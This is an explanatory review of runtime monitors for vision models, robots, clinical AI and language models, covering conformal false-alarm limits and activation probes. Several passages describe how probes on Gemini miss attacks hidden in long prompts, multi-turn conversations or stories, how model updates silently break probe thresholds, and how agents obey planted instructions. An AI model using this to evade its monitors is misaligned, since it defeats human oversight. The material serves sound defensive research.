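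The simulation described earlier showed that even a perfect detector of unusual images would miss some errors. The usual scores, which measure how well a monitor finds unusual images, might still be useful if they identified the monitor that best finds wrong answers. To test this, Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors: a box monitor, the Mahalanobis distance, and the softmax and energy scores, each with and without ReAct. They ranked the monitors in 54 scenarios, both on finding unusual images and on finding wrong answers.

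The monitors ranked differently at catching wrong answers than at finding unusual, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of wrong answers but did not stand out at finding unusual images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest when the researchers scored the monitors on wrong answers. An engineer who chose a monitor by its published OOD score could easily pick one that is worse at catching wrong answers.

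The box monitor's average recall of 77% came with an average precision of 68%. These figures aren't comparable with the far worse ones from the runway experiment, because many of the box monitor's 54 scenarios contain new kinds of object, which the network can't get right, or images altered to fool it. When errors are that common, an alarm is much more likely to be right.

Rejecting unusual inputs can be reasonable even when the model would have handled them correctly, because nobody has tested the model on such inputs and a correct answer may be luck. This justifies accepting some loss of availability, but the loss should still count in the monitor's score.

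### From wrong answers to accidents

Counting wrong answers measures harm only indirectly, because some wrong answers are harmless. For example, a car's detector might miss a pedestrian who is standing safely on the pavement. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing a monitor inside the whole system, by running the same simulated scenarios with and without it.

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car that brakes when its detector finds a pedestrian in the danger zone ahead. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost too much contrast or if a detection appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

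The monitor performed better on individual frames than over whole runs. Frame by frame, it caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. Without the monitor, about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in a collision. It prevented only half of those collisions and cut the car's driving time by 80%.

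An availability cost of 0.065 means that the monitor raised a false alarm on about 8.6% of the sound frames. A single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so the small risks on each frame added up. If false alarms were independent, the chance of getting through just 30 sound frames without one would be 0.914³⁰, or about 7%.

False alarms can also reduce safety. In another test, a drone that had lost its position had to choose a landing spot from a camera image, and the monitor rejected spots that seemed to contain a road or a building. It removed 81% of the hazard when measured spot by spot, but only about a third when measured by where the drone would come down. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, so rejecting a good spot can be dangerous.

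### Monitoring safety directly

A monitor could try to predict harm instead of checking whether the input is unusual. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They motivate it with a standard exercise in which a small neural network moves a cart to keep a pole upright. When they changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, the motion often looked very unlike anything in training. In many of these settings the pole still stayed well within its safe limits, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would have raised a false alarm.

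Their monitor starts from a safety rule, such as "stay more than 5.4 metres from every other car for the next five steps". A neural network predicts the car's path from its last five states, and the monitor computes the margin:

margin = smallest predicted distance − required distance.

If the closest predicted approach is 6.0 metres, the margin is 0.6. The monitor raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance based on the errors in its recent predictions. The path predictor also gets further training on cases it predicted badly. The alarm names the rule that the car is about to break, which gives an operator a reason they can use.

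Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track and was tested with up to five. The monitor caught 98% of upcoming violations, an average of 4.9 steps ahead out of a possible five, but its precision was 59%. Without the allowance and the extra training, it caught 82%, with a precision of 71%. On a small simulated car that had lost five of its laser sensor's 21 beams, the full method raised the share of violations caught from 48% to 94%, but precision fell from 100% to 76%.

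These results depend on the monitor knowing the positions of the car and all obstacles without error, which is much the same assumption that the simplex architecture relies on. The method therefore can't replace checks on perception.

### A second opinion on brain scans

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested a monitor on a commercial product that detects bleeding in head CT scans and is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals can't inspect how the product works internally, so the Stanford team trained five networks to do the same task and counted how many agreed with it on each scan. They call the monitor the Ensembled Monitoring Model.

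Each scan falls into one of three groups, depending on how many of the five networks agree with the detector. If all five agree, the radiologist can be more confident than usual in the detector's answer. If the detector reports a bleed and at most two networks agree, or if it reports no bleed and none agree, confidence is lower, and the radiologist should set the answer aside and read the scan conventionally. For any other count, confidence stays about the same.

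The team tested this on 2,919 scans, of which 45% showed a bleed. The detector was wrong on 592 of them, mostly because it missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds. When all five networks agreed with the detector, it was wrong 8.5% of the time. Otherwise, it was wrong 35% of the time.

But all five networks also agreed with the detector on 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter. In 117 of these cases, the patient had a bleed that the detector and all five networks missed. Most of the 138 scans showed a very faint bleed or something that resembled one, such as a calcification. Fang and colleagues worry that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. They also don't know whether the manufacturer trained its detector on the same public scans they used for their networks, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

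The benefit depends on prevalence, the share of scans that really show a bleed. At Stanford this ranged from about 7% in the emergency units to 35% among in-patients. The team resampled its data to simulate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%, and assumed that radiologists would correct every error the monitor flagged. When the detector reported a bleed, accuracy rose by 4.7%, 11% and 38% respectively, relative to the starting level, with false-alarm rates of 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. When it reported no bleed, accuracy rose by 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%, with false-alarm rates of 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%. Fang and colleagues conclude that alarms on "no bleed" answers are worthwhile only at 30% prevalence.

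These percentages are hard to compare, however. The gains are relative to the accuracy of one kind of answer, while the false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans. Converted into approximate counts per 1,000 scans, the published figures give a different picture:

| Prevalence | "Bleed" answers: errors corrected | "Bleed" answers: false alarms | "No bleed" answers: missed bleeds found | "No bleed" answers: false alarms |
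|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

When bleeds are rare, "no bleed" is nearly always right, so the monitor has few errors to find but just as many chances to raise a false alarm. At 5% prevalence, it would still find about four missed bleeds, while prompting 14 unnecessary second looks. Fang and colleagues count that as a loss. A hospital might reasonably disagree, since a missed bleed is far worse than a few wasted minutes. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each failure caught, and comparing percentages alone leaves that decision out.

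### What test sets leave out

All of these tests contain far more failures than a system fit for use would produce, so the monitors' precision would be lower in deployment.

Researchers also choose which problems to test their monitors on. The runway dataset includes real landing footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained the model only on synthetic images. They used software to add the fog and noise to one image at a time. A real approach produces a continuous series of images, in which one bad frame may not matter but 50 in a row do. Guerin and colleagues warn that a result holds only for the model and operating conditions tested, and that the same monitoring method may perform quite differently elsewhere.

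Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that their monitor's performance varied with patients' gender, age and race, probably because the training scans under-represented some groups or differed from the test scans.

Conditions also change after deployment. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, lists changing patient populations, disease prevalence, clinical workflows and human factors among the things that technical measures taken before deployment don't capture. Hospitals often need correct diagnoses to check an AI tool against, and producing these takes time and expert work. The brain-scan study also didn't test the assumption that radiologists correct every flagged error, since no radiologist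 acted on an alarm.

Evidence from routine use could settle some of this, but little exists. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into clinical practice since 2019, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, found few published reports of practical experience with monitoring such tools.

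## Can a monitor guarantee a limit on false alarms?

Operators want to know a monitor's false alarm rate in advance, but counting false alarms after a test only shows how the monitor did on that test. Statisticians can choose an alarm threshold in several ways that keep the rate below a stated limit. The proofs are sound, but they rely on assumptions that ordinary changes in a system or its surroundings can break.

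### Setting the threshold

A simple way to get a 5% false-alarm rate is to set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of normal test cases exceed. Conformal prediction makes this idea exact. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) explains that it works with any anomaly score and needs only scores from normal cases. Developers must keep these calibration cases out of training.

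Let n be the number of calibration scores and α the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. The standard rule, which *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) sets out, puts the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score is above the threshold.

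With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so four calibration scores lie above the threshold. If a new sound case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only in places 96 to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 100. In general the chance is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and rounding k up keeps this at or below α. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, k is larger than n, and the rule gives no usable threshold for a 5% limit.

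That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. A set with unusually low scores gives a threshold that is too low, and the engineers can't tell that this has happened. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how many cases a stronger promise requires, namely 95% confidence that the threshold actually in use keeps false alarms to 5%. The most cautious choice is the highest calibration score. It is too low only if all m calibration cases happened to come from the lowest-scoring 95% of sound cases. For independent cases the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, which must be at most 0.05, so

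m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The engineers therefore need at least 59 independent safe cases for a 5% limit, or 29 for a 10% limit. Fifty-nine images from a single landing would not be independent, because successive images are nearly alike. With 100 independent cases, the engineers can use the second-highest score as the alarm threshold for a 5% limit. The ordinary conformal rule would use the fifth-highest, which supports only a looser limit of 8.9% at this level of confidence.

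### The assumption behind the limit

The ordinary conformal rule assumes exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as a joint distribution of scores that stays the same when the scores are reordered. This means that if somebody shuffled the new case in with the calibration cases, nobody could pick it out better than by chance. Gao's stronger guarantee also requires the cases to be independent.

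The assumption fails when the environment changes. Suppose engineers calibrate a landing monitor on summer approaches, the scores of good images follow a bell curve, and 5% of those scores exceed the threshold. If snow then raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to about 26%. A change that lowered every score by the same amount would cut the rate to 0.4%, but the scores of bad images would probably fall as well, and the monitor would miss more of them.

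Changes to the system itself can also void the limit on false alarms. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that updating a controller may do this, because the new controller can lead to different situations and therefore different scores.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) offers a partial remedy by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble current conditions. This only approximates the right threshold, and engineers must know roughly how the inputs have changed. Preparing for any change at any moment makes predictions much less informative. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) considers a method that predicts a range for each new value and must keep the running share of misses below α. A sudden change can cause a miss at any step, and one miss at step t already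 brings the share to 1/t. With α = 0.05, for the first 19 steps the method must therefore nearly always give a range that includes every possible number.

Engineers may not notice when a guaranteed limit on false alarms no longer holds. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) points out that checking a conformal guarantee requires the correct answers, which a deployed monitor doesn't have.

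### From single checks to whole runs

A monitor on a robot or an aircraft checks many times during a run, and a limit on each check is not a limit on the run. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm over ten checks, and a 64% chance over 20. This effect kept stopping the simulated car in the pedestrian test. The calculation assumes that checks are independent, but checks on successive images rarely are. Without that assumption, the chance over ten checks could be anywhere from 5%, if all the false alarms fall in the same runs, to 50%, if no two fall in the same run.

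The way out is to calibrate on whole runs. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, did this for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network reads the model's activations and gives each moment of a run a failure score between 0 and 1. Park and colleagues trained it using only the outcome of each run, success or failure. They then built a threshold that varies over the run, known as a conformal band:

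1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups, with 30% in the first and 70% in the second.
2. From the first group, calculate the average score μₜ at each moment t and the spread σₜ, which is the largest deviation from that average once outlying runs are set aside.
3. For each run in the second group, find how far its score sₜ ever rose above the average, relative to the spread: D = max over t of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ.
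4. Find the value h that only a share α of these D values exceed, and set the threshold at each moment to μₜ + hσₜ.

The third step reduces each run to a single number, so the argument about 99 scores now applies to 99 runs. A successful run sets off a false alarm at any point only if its D reaches h, so α limits false alarms over the whole run. The band also changes over the course of the task. Suppose h is 2. At the start of a run, with an average of 0.05 and a spread of 0.02, the threshold is 0.09. Halfway through, when the arm is grasping things and even good runs look shaky, the average might be 0.20 and the spread 0.10, making the threshold 0.40. A score of 0.3 would raise an alarm at the start but not halfway through.

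Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs the monitor flags and the share of successful runs it doesn't flag. Chance is 50%. On a simulated benchmark of long household tasks, their monitor scored 85% with the control model OpenVLA and 89% with another, π0. It did about as well on tasks absent from its training, scoring 83% and 89%. With OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 67% to 51% on new tasks. On a second, harder benchmark, the new monitor scored 86% on familiar tasks and 71% on new ones. On a real arm that moved cubes and kitchen items, it scored between 91% and 97%.

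The band made the most difference with π0. On new tasks it gave 89%, compared with 70% for a single conformal threshold and 71% for a fixed threshold of 0.5. With OpenVLA, the two conformal methods were almost level. On average, the alarms came before the failure began, by 2% to 8% of the run's length. The AI model GPT-5.2 judged the timing from video, and human raters agreed with 91% of a sample of its judgements.

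The limits were loose. Park and colleagues averaged their results over α values of 15%, 20% and 25%, and at 25% the monitor could interrupt up to a quarter of successful runs and still meet the limit. They report balanced accuracy rather than the false-alarm rate, so their results don't show whether the monitor stayed within these limits. For familiar tasks on the real arm, they had at most 12 calibration runs. That leaves about eight for the third step, which is too few to guarantee any limit below 1/9, or about 11%. For new tasks, they calibrated on familiar ones. They acknowledge that exchangeability then holds only approximately, though successful runs did produce similar scores on both.

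### Betting against a safety certificate

An anytime-valid test needs no calibration set. It accumulates evidence during a run, and its limit on false alarms holds however often the monitor checks and whenever it stops. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use such a test to check a safety argument while the system runs.

The argument is a barrier certificate, a function B that gives each state of the system a danger value. B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, its expected next value must be no higher than its current one:

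E[B(next state)] ≤ B(current state).

If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. A robot that starts where B is 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of staying safe forever. But developers often learn B from data, and the last condition may fail in states they never sampled or after the environment changes.

The monitor works like a gambler who suspects that the certificate is wrong. It starts with M = 1 and bets at each step that B will rise. If the stake is λ and B changes by δ, then

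new M = M × (1 + λδ).

With a stake of 5, a rise of 0.03 multiplies M by 1.15 and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.90. The stake depends on how B has moved recently. It is zero when B has mostly been falling, and it is capped so that M can't go negative. If the certificate is valid, B has no tendency to rise, so no choice of stakes gives the gambler an advantage.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets a favourable bet has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20, for example, their final total can't average more than 1, so they can't reach 20 more than one time in 20. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when M reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, the chance of this happening at any point in the run is at most 5%, however many steps the run has.

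Cao and colleagues first simulated simple systems, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. With valid certificates and a 5% limit on false alarms, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. They then tested two invalid certificates. A disturbance made the first invalid partway through the run, and the second was learned incorrectly in training, so it was invalid from the start. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states with the first certificate and 79% with the second. With a simpler monitor that only compared B with its starting value, these figures were 18% and 24%.

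A "false alarm" here is an alarm raised while the certificate is still valid, so an alarm can be correct even when the system is not in danger. In a million runs of the disturbed system, a stricter version of the monitor raised an alarm in 47%. Those alarms were correct because the certificate no longer held, but none of those runs left the safe region.

The next test used a simulated robot arm, three household tasks and six faults, such as commands rotated by 90 degrees or a constant push on the hand. Each alarm stopped the arm. Cao and colleagues set α to 10% and tried three versions of the alarm boundary, because a lower boundary early in the run catches faults sooner but weakens the guarantee. The limits in the table come from their formula.

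| Value of M needed for an alarm | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 |
| About 3.7 at first, rising to 10 | 27% | 19 |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 40 |
| About 546 at first, falling to 10 | 10% | 65 |

The main result, a drop from 83 dangerous runs to 19, therefore comes with a false-alarm limit of 27% rather than the nominal 10%. None of the 30 runs without a fault set off an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 9.5%. Some faults drove the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm. The weaker of two constant pushes never drove the arm out, but it set off alarms in half of its 30 runs.

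The limit also applies to one run at a time. At 5% per run, 100 runs with a valid certificate could produce five false alarms on average. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the runs if the operator wants a limit on all of them together. For 100 runs, that raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 2,000, which makes the monitor slower to detect a real problem.

### A test on language models

Gao tested whether monitors that read a language model's activations can stay within a limit and still catch enough bad cases to be useful. The monitors in the table combine a probe with a second predictor that uses only information visible from outside the model. Gao set the thresholds for 95% confidence on a separate set of calibration cases, but 52 of the 969 requests in the refusal test were also in that set.

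| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | False alarms at 5% setting | Cases caught at 5% setting | False alarms at 10% setting | Cases caught at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| The model will refuse | 0.93 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| The agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.80 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| The browser agent will fail at its task | 0.87 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

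The first two monitors kept within their limits. The refusal monitor did nearly as well on the 762 requests that were not in the training or calibration data, catching 71% and 77%. Reading the activations clearly helped, since the outside predictor alone caught only 38% of high-stakes requests at the 5% setting. But Gao had required a monitor to catch at least 80% at both settings, and neither monitor did.

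The third row concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent retrieves with a tool. Gao ran each case ten times and counted an alarm on any safe attempt as a false alarm for the case. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at its 5% setting. A monitor can have a high AUROC if it scores most bad attempts above most safe ones, but a strict threshold has to be above nearly all the safe ones, including the few with very high scores. The AUROC also compares single attempts, while the threshold has to allow for the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case.

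Three other monitors exceeded their false-alarm limits. With thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms, the rate was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases) for a probe on the last word-piece of the request, and 20.0% for both the outside predictor and the combined monitor. Gao calculates that the probe would give 14 or more false alarms only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The users' tasks had changed, but the agent, the code and the thresholds had not. A low average can also hide a high rate on particular tasks. At the 5% setting, the outside predictor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging application Slack.

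The test was small, with only 38 bad cases, and Gao had decided beforehand that it needed at least 40. It also counted ten attempts as one case, as a deliberate stress test, so the figures don't apply to an agent that tries each task once. The results are good evidence that a monitor can fail despite a high AUROC and a properly calculated threshold, but they are too limited to show reliably how often that happens.

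For the browser agent, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 that a 10% limit requires. The monitor therefore had no threshold and raised no alarms, so Gao does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

Monitors might work better if developers train them for the strict settings that operators will use. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained for the 10% setting. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the catch rate at that setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. When Gao trained for the 5% setting, however, the catch rate dropped from 72% to 57%.

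### Misses, changed conditions and reasons

A monitor that produced random numbers could meet a 5% limit on false alarms perfectly well. It would also catch only 5% of failures.

Engineers could in principle limit misses by the same method, using a calibration set of failures. Fifty-nine independent failures would give 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of failures. But serious failures are rare in a system fit for use, and future ones may not resemble those in the calibration set. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider an absolute guarantee infeasible in an open environment. They propose estimating the error rate separately within each box of stored activations, with a stated confidence for each estimate, but they leave combining the estimates into one figure for the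 whole system to future work.

When conditions change, the alarm rate alone doesn't show whether the model is failing more often. If alarms become more frequent in winter, the model may be making more errors, or snow may have raised the scores of images that it still handles correctly. Somebody has to check a sample of the rejected images to find out which.

The threshold is calculated only from the monitor's score, so it does not affect whether the explanation is true. A landing monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms keeps that limit whether its message names fog, a dirty lens or no cause. The alarm in Cao and colleagues' test has an exact meaning, but it would still mislead an operator if a designer labelled it "about to leave the safe region", because on the disturbed system that message would have been wrong every time.

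## What do the internal activations of language models and robot policies reveal?

The distance and box monitors described earlier can show only that a model's activations look unfamiliar. A probe tests for something specific, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a robot arm that is about to miss its target, so its alarm indicates the type of problem. Much of the recent work on probes concerns large language models and the vision-language-action models that control robots.

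### How to train a probe

1. Developers run the model on example inputs and record its activations at one layer, often near the middle. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the layer produces a list of numbers x for each token.
2. They label each example, such as 1 for an attack request and 0 for a harmless one.
3. They give each number in x a weight. The token's score is w·x, which means each number times its weight, all added up.
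4. They combine the scores of all n tokens into one. The simplest way is to average them and turn the result into a probability: p = σ(b + (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ), where b is a constant and σ, as before, keeps p between 0 and 1.
5. A standard fitting procedure adjusts w and b until p is high for examples labelled 1 and low for those labelled 0. The model itself doesn't change.
6. Using separate examples, they choose the threshold above which p raises an alarm.

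A probe needs little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. With 4,000 activations per token, a linear probe adds 4,000 multiplications per token. A second language model with 4 billion parameters would add roughly 4 billion.

The fourth step, combining the token scores, can cause both missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of a prompt describe an attack and score 5 each, while all others score −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the attack in the longer prompt. Taking the highest token score gives 5 in both cases, but a long harmless prompt may contain one stray token that also scores 5 and causes a false alarm. A compromise is to average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The attack still scores 5, while a stray token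 with nine ordinary neighbours scores only −0.4.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using almost entirely short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and attack requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

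| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
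| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in the average, but that wasn't enough for long prompts. Using the highest token scores instead produced far too many false alarms. The window design solved the problem without any long training examples. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, also found a design that worked on long prompts. No probe handled every case, and the window design missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and two-fifths of the disguised ones.

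Kramár and colleagues compared the monitors' overall performance using a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their best new probe had an error of 2.50%, which was lower than the smaller Flash Lite's 3.71% but higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results contradict their statement that the probe beat all the language models they tried. The probes' main advantage is cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower than that of a language-model classifier.

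In the cheapest good solution, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, fewer than a tenth of the total, to a language model. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini.

### When the model changes and the probe doesn't

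A probe is fitted to one version of a model, but companies update their models often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and left them unchanged while the models went through twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and seven involved fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. The four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. With several layers and repeated training runs, this made 2,520 tests.

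Quantization did little damage. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of those tests and never dropped below 0.70, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 45% of tests and ended below 0.70 in about 14%. The monitor for personal information was the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of its tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals.

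The low figure for refusals may not hold elsewhere. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between fine-tuning and quantization, but in its experiments, refusal fine-tuning clearly degraded ordinary probes on XSTest, the prompt collection Duan used for the refusal monitor.

After an update, a model's activations usually still contain the information a probe needs, but encode it differently. Suppose a model has two activations, which are (2, 0) for harmful prompts and (−2, 0) for harmless ones, and the probe uses only the first number. If fine-tuning changes these to (0, 2) and (0, −2), the two kinds of prompt are as easy to separate as before, but the old probe gives both a score of 0. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance.

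New probes need labelled examples, so Duan also tried a repair that doesn't. Developers run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fit a matrix that converts each new activation vector into roughly the old one. They then apply the old probe to the converted activations. In a set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by the lenient standard of regaining at least half of the lost AUROC. The typical result was much better. The personal-information probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

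An update can do another kind of damage that AUROC doesn't show. If it raises every score equally, AUROC stays the same but false alarms increase, as with the snow in the earlier landing example. Gao's results showed that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows that an update can spoil a threshold that used to work. Shire and Kim set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and made 18 comparisons before and after public model updates. None of the 18 probes had degraded by Duan's criteria, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the comparisons. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006. In another case the rate fell by more than 90%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%.

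Developers can fix this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the threshold again. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this, it brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4% of its target. Converting the activations, as Duan did, often wasn't enough to restore the rate, so developers who use this method should also reset the threshold.

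### Robots that fall behind

Earlier monitors for robots mostly watched the robot from outside. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, a monitor for robot policies, the models that choose a robot's movements. A policy plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel raises an alarm if the plans keep differing where they overlap. This check misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, so a vision-language model also watches the video and judges whether the task is progressing. The two checks together caught over 97% of failures, but the vision-language model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer.

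*SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector of the same name that reads the policy's activations instead. When a policy was failing, its activations tended to fall in the same region, whatever the task. SAFE is a small network that learns to recognise this region from successful and failed runs, and adds less than a millisecond per step. Across four simulated test settings, its average AUROC was about 0.82 on familiar tasks. On new tasks it was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

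Collecting failures is expensive and can break things. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid this with a label that comes free with every successful run, the share of the task still to go. At step t of a run that takes T steps, this is 1 − t/T. They fit a linear probe to predict it from the activations. At run time, the monitor compares the prediction with what is normal at that point:

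lag = predicted share left − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose μ is 200 steps. At step 100, half of the task should be left. If the probe's prediction is 0.8, the lag is 0.3, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.2 raises an alarm.

They tested this on the policy π0.5, with 600 simulated runs and 120 runs on a real arm. They compared it with SAFE, with the part of Sentinel that compares plans, and with FIPER, a monitor in which one part looks for unfamiliar images and another measures uncertainty about the next movements. The simulation columns show how well each monitor separated whole failed runs from successful ones, and the real-arm column shows the same for failed and sound moments.

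| Monitor | What it reads | AUROC, simulation, all tasks | AUROC, simulation, new tasks | AUROC, real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SAFE, simple network | Activations | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, network with memory | Activations | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| FIPER, image part | Images | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| FIPER, movement part | Planned movements | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
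| Sentinel, plan comparison | Planned movements | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The image monitor did well until the tasks changed, presumably because a new task looks unfamiliar even when it is going well. The progress probe held up best, even though its training included no failures. It was also the fastest, at about 0.03 milliseconds per check. The figures from the real robot arm are rough because there were only 20 runs per task. On pouring coffee beans, the progress probe's AUROC was 0.26, far worse than chance, when its training included that task, and 0.84 when it didn't.

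The progress probe also detects failures late. With a 5% false-alarm rate in simulation, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through a run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. The version of SAFE with memory had caught 11%, 37% and 72% at the same points. Some of the probe's delay follows from its formula. The predicted share left can hardly exceed 1, so a quarter of the way through a normal run the lag can be at most about 0.25, even if the robot has done nothing.

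A detector meant to prevent failures has to raise the alarm before they happen. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues therefore trained a probe only on the part of each failed run before things went wrong (*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, 2026). They measured the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Guessing would score about 20%. The probe scored 67% to 75% on familiar simulated tasks and 39% to 48% on new ones, better than SAFE in most settings. On new tasks with a real robot, it scored 26% and SAFE 25%, neither much better than guessing.

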